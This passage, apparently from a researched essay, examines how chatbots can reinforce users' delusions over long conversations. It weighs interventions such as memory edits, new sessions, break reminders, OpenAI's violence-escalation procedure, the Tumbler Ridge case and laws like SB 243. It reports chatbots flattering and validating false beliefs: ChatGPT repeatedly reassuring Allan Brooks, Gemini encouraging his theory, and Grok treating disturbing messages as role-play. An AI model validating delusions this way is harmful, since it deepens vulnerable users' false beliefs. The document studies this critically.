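Repeating the instruction might still help over months. Repetition is meant to keep an instruction from wearing off, and twelve turns may be too few for a single instruction to wear off. The scores may also be slightly biased. The researchers hid the prompts from the judges, but a simple program could still use the chatbot's wording to identify which of three policies it had been given 55.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance.

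*AI Psychosis*, a simulation study, tested an even lighter intervention. It gave the model a running delusion score and asked it to respond "accordingly", without explaining how. This still curbed the growth of delusion-related language. However, GPT-5 played the users, imitating real Reddit users in one to three sentences, and a language model may de-escalate more readily than a person when the chatbot does.

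### Old notes and new sessions

Correcting a stored memory seems a weak remedy by itself. In tests by Mao and colleagues, asking an agent to correct or delete a note reduced later errors only slightly. Silent deletion is also risky, because if the bookkeeper noticed that her investigation had vanished from the chatbot's memory, she might well take it as further evidence of tampering. Adding the missing remark about rounding would be safer, and would make the note more accurate even if she were right about the invoices.

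A new session removes the earlier replies that a chatbot tends to stay consistent with. Mehta and colleagues found that this consistency was the strongest factor sustaining delusional content. Gemini dismissed Allan Brooks's theory when he described it in a new chat, but encouraged it when journalists later gave the model an excerpt from the middle of his old chat. Adler recommends that companies nudge users to start new chats more often.

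Starting a fresh session may be the wrong advice for some models. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) had people rate five models' replies to a simulated user with delusional beliefs. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro did badly and tended to get worse as the conversation grew. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant did well and intervened more strongly when they had the same history. A fresh session would help the first three models but deprive the other two of the evidence they were using. It would also achieve little if persistent memory brought the old story back.

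### Break reminders and direct questions

OpenAI's safety researchers proposed break reminders after a four-week study with MIT, whose findings about heavy users were published in March 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and that the idea went unused for months, until reports emerged of severe effects on some users. By late August, OpenAI said ChatGPT was nudging people to take a break during very long sessions.

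No published study appears to have tested whether these reminders shorten chats or change beliefs. Research on gambling suggests the effect may be small. In 2015 Auer and Griffiths compared two pop-up messages that online slot-machine players saw after 1,000 games in a row. After a plain message, 0.67% of players stopped, compared with 1.39% after a message that added feedback on their play. If chatbot reminders work about as rarely, they are worth having only because they barely inconvenience users who are well. They would also miss the bookkeeper, whose sessions are short.

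Asking the user directly can give the company information that no detector has. The novelist, for example, could easily have said whether the messages were role-play. According to the Observer's investigation *AI Psychosis: A Mental Health Crisis for the 21st Century* (2026), Nicholls found that Grok often treated disturbing messages as role-play without checking whether the user meant them that way.

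Asking a user who believes the story what would change her mind is probably more useful. The chatbot could ask the bookkeeper what she would expect to see if the digits came only from rounding. That question would also help an honest investigator, so flagging a user by mistake does little harm. But a user can give a sensible answer and still believe the story, and the chatbot still has to respond well. Brooks, for example, asked for reality checks himself, and ChatGPT reassured him every time.

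### When the response does the harm

Morrin told the Observer that psychiatrists try to challenge a delusion gently without endorsing it. When a chatbot has agreed with a user for weeks, abruptly refusing to discuss the subject is a harsh challenge. In the tests by Nicholls and colleagues, the safer models often drew on the relationship they had built with the user and took responsibility for their earlier mistakes. This explains the change of tone. Without an explanation, a user who believes they are being persecuted may conclude that somebody has interfered with the chatbot.

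It may be hard to train a model to be both gentle and firm. *Lost in Delusion* cites evidence that training chatbots for warmth makes them validate more false beliefs.

Users who regard a chatbot as a companion can also grieve when it changes or disappears. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers after its first attempt to retire the model caused a backlash. Some users held a funeral when the company withdrew it in February 2026. These reactions show that users were attached to the model, but not how many suffered lasting harm.

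Such a loss can be dangerous when it becomes part of a delusion. Klee's *He Had a Mental Breakdown Talking to ChatGPT. Then Police Killed Him* (2025), in Rolling Stone, describes the case of Alex Taylor, who had a history of serious mental illness. He came to believe that OpenAI had killed a conscious being inside ChatGPT whom he loved. His father called the police during the crisis, and officers shot and killed Taylor when he ran at them with a knife.

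Suspending the user seems a poor response to drift alone. It could confirm a story about persecution, and the user could take the story to a less careful chatbot. Suspension is much easier to justify when someone is using the chatbot to plan violence. No published experiment seems to have compared suddenly withdrawing the chatbot with gradually changing its behaviour.

### How OpenAI escalates a case

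OpenAI set out its procedure for possible violence in April 2026.

1. Automated systems flag an account or a conversation.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged activity in context and dismisses it, bans the user or passes the case on.
3. For a small number of cases, staff investigate further and assess the risk with structured criteria.
4. If they find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, the company notifies the police.

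A ban can extend to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal. A user can meet the criteria for police involvement without stating a target, a method and a time. This matters for drift because someone may be dangerous without writing anything that looks like a plan.

The procedure relies on reviewers having time to read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages. According to the Khaleej Times reprint of Hill and Valentino-DeVries's article, OpenAI's investigators in early 2025 searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

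In August 2025, OpenAI said that it might report an imminent threat against someone else but was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The April 2026 procedure still mentions the police only for harm to others, so the distinction seems to remain for adults. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote in September 2025 that the company would try to reach a suicidal teenager's parents and, if it couldn't, would contact the authorities when harm was imminent.

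There are good reasons for the distinction. A potential victim has no say in what the user tells the chatbot and may have no other warning. Suicidal users might stop confiding in a chatbot that could send officers to their door, and Taylor's death shows how badly such a visit can go. But therapists can break confidentiality to prevent a suicide as well as a killing. Privacy is also a weaker argument when a delusion is driving the user's decisions.

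Alerting a trusted contact is a compromise between telling no one and calling the police. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a feature that would let adults name one, and the company later explained that the contact would be notified when the user might need support. Because users choose the contact while they are well, the bookkeeper could have named a friend before she fell out with her sister.

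The contact also has to understand the problem. The Observer describes Jim, a 51-year-old sign-maker who came to believe that Grok was alive and stopped sleeping. His family sought help from paramedics and several hospitals, while encouraging him to use his laptop because nothing else kept him still. If they had received a notification that mentioned only "distress", they would not have learned from it that the laptop might be part of the cause.

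Alerts can also fail to arrive. OpenAI has a system for notifying parents, but *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that the system did not notify them. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media found that other promised protections for teenagers did not work either.

### Tumbler Ridge

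On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five children at her former school before dying by suicide. OpenAI had flagged her conversations about gun violence in June 2025 and banned her account, but it had not told the police.

British Columbia sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, the province alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. The allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, and no court has ruled on it.

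If this is true, the detector and the reviewers both performed correctly, and the failure came at the last step. A more sensitive classifier would not have helped. The ban also did nothing to protect the people around her, because the company could no longer monitor that account and did not pass the warning to anyone else.

It is harder to say what rule OpenAI should have followed. When lives are at stake, *B* is very large, so even a fairly small chance of violence could justify a call. But if one in 1,000 users with similar conversations went on to attack someone, reporting all of them would send the police to 999 people who would never have attacked anyone. OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed to judge how realistic this example is. Outsiders can't judge the decision about the shooter either, because the company has refused to give the province the shooter's chat history, according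 to the province's attorney general in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026).

The case is also a poor model for most drift. Van Rootselaar's conversations were about gun violence, which a classifier can recognise in one session. The bookkeeper never threatens anyone, so a lower threshold for calling the police would make no difference to her.

### What the law demands

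California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is one of the first laws on companion chatbots. It defines them partly by their ability to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, but the duties it imposes mostly concern what happens within a single interaction.

- Operators must have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and it must include referring users at risk to crisis services.
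- They must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled.
- If they know that a user is a minor, they must show a reminder at least every three hours of continuing use to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.
- From July 2027 they must report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. These duties don't mention delusions or require a company to compare sessions. The bookkeeper is an adult who never mentions suicide, so the company behind her chatbot could comply fully without anyone noticing her decline.

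In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general addressed delusions directly in a letter to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies. They asked for independent audits, published timelines for detecting and responding to "sycophantic and delusional outputs", and notices to users who had been exposed to harmful ones. The letter has no legal force of its own, but the attorneys general warned that such outputs might already break existing laws. They didn't explicitly ask for user-level monitoring, but a company can't notify users after a session has ended unless it keeps some record of who received what. The request for notices therefore comes closer to calling for such monitoring than SB 243 does.

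Lawsuits could go further, because a court can examine what a company knew over the whole period. By April 2026 the Observer had identified at least 26 lawsuits and reported cases of death or serious psychiatric harm linked to chatbots, with 14 suits continuing. One of the best-known suits is over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege in their complaint that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, and that the rate rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. If that is right, even a weekly count of flags would have shown the escalation. OpenAI disputes the family's account, says the complaint quotes his chats selectively, and has argued that he broke its terms of service.

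Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that witnesses have filed 30 new suits, which British Columbia's premier blamed on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation. The province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Such an order could require OpenAI to consider a user's earlier sessions, which neither SB 243 nor the letter from the attorneys general expressly requires.
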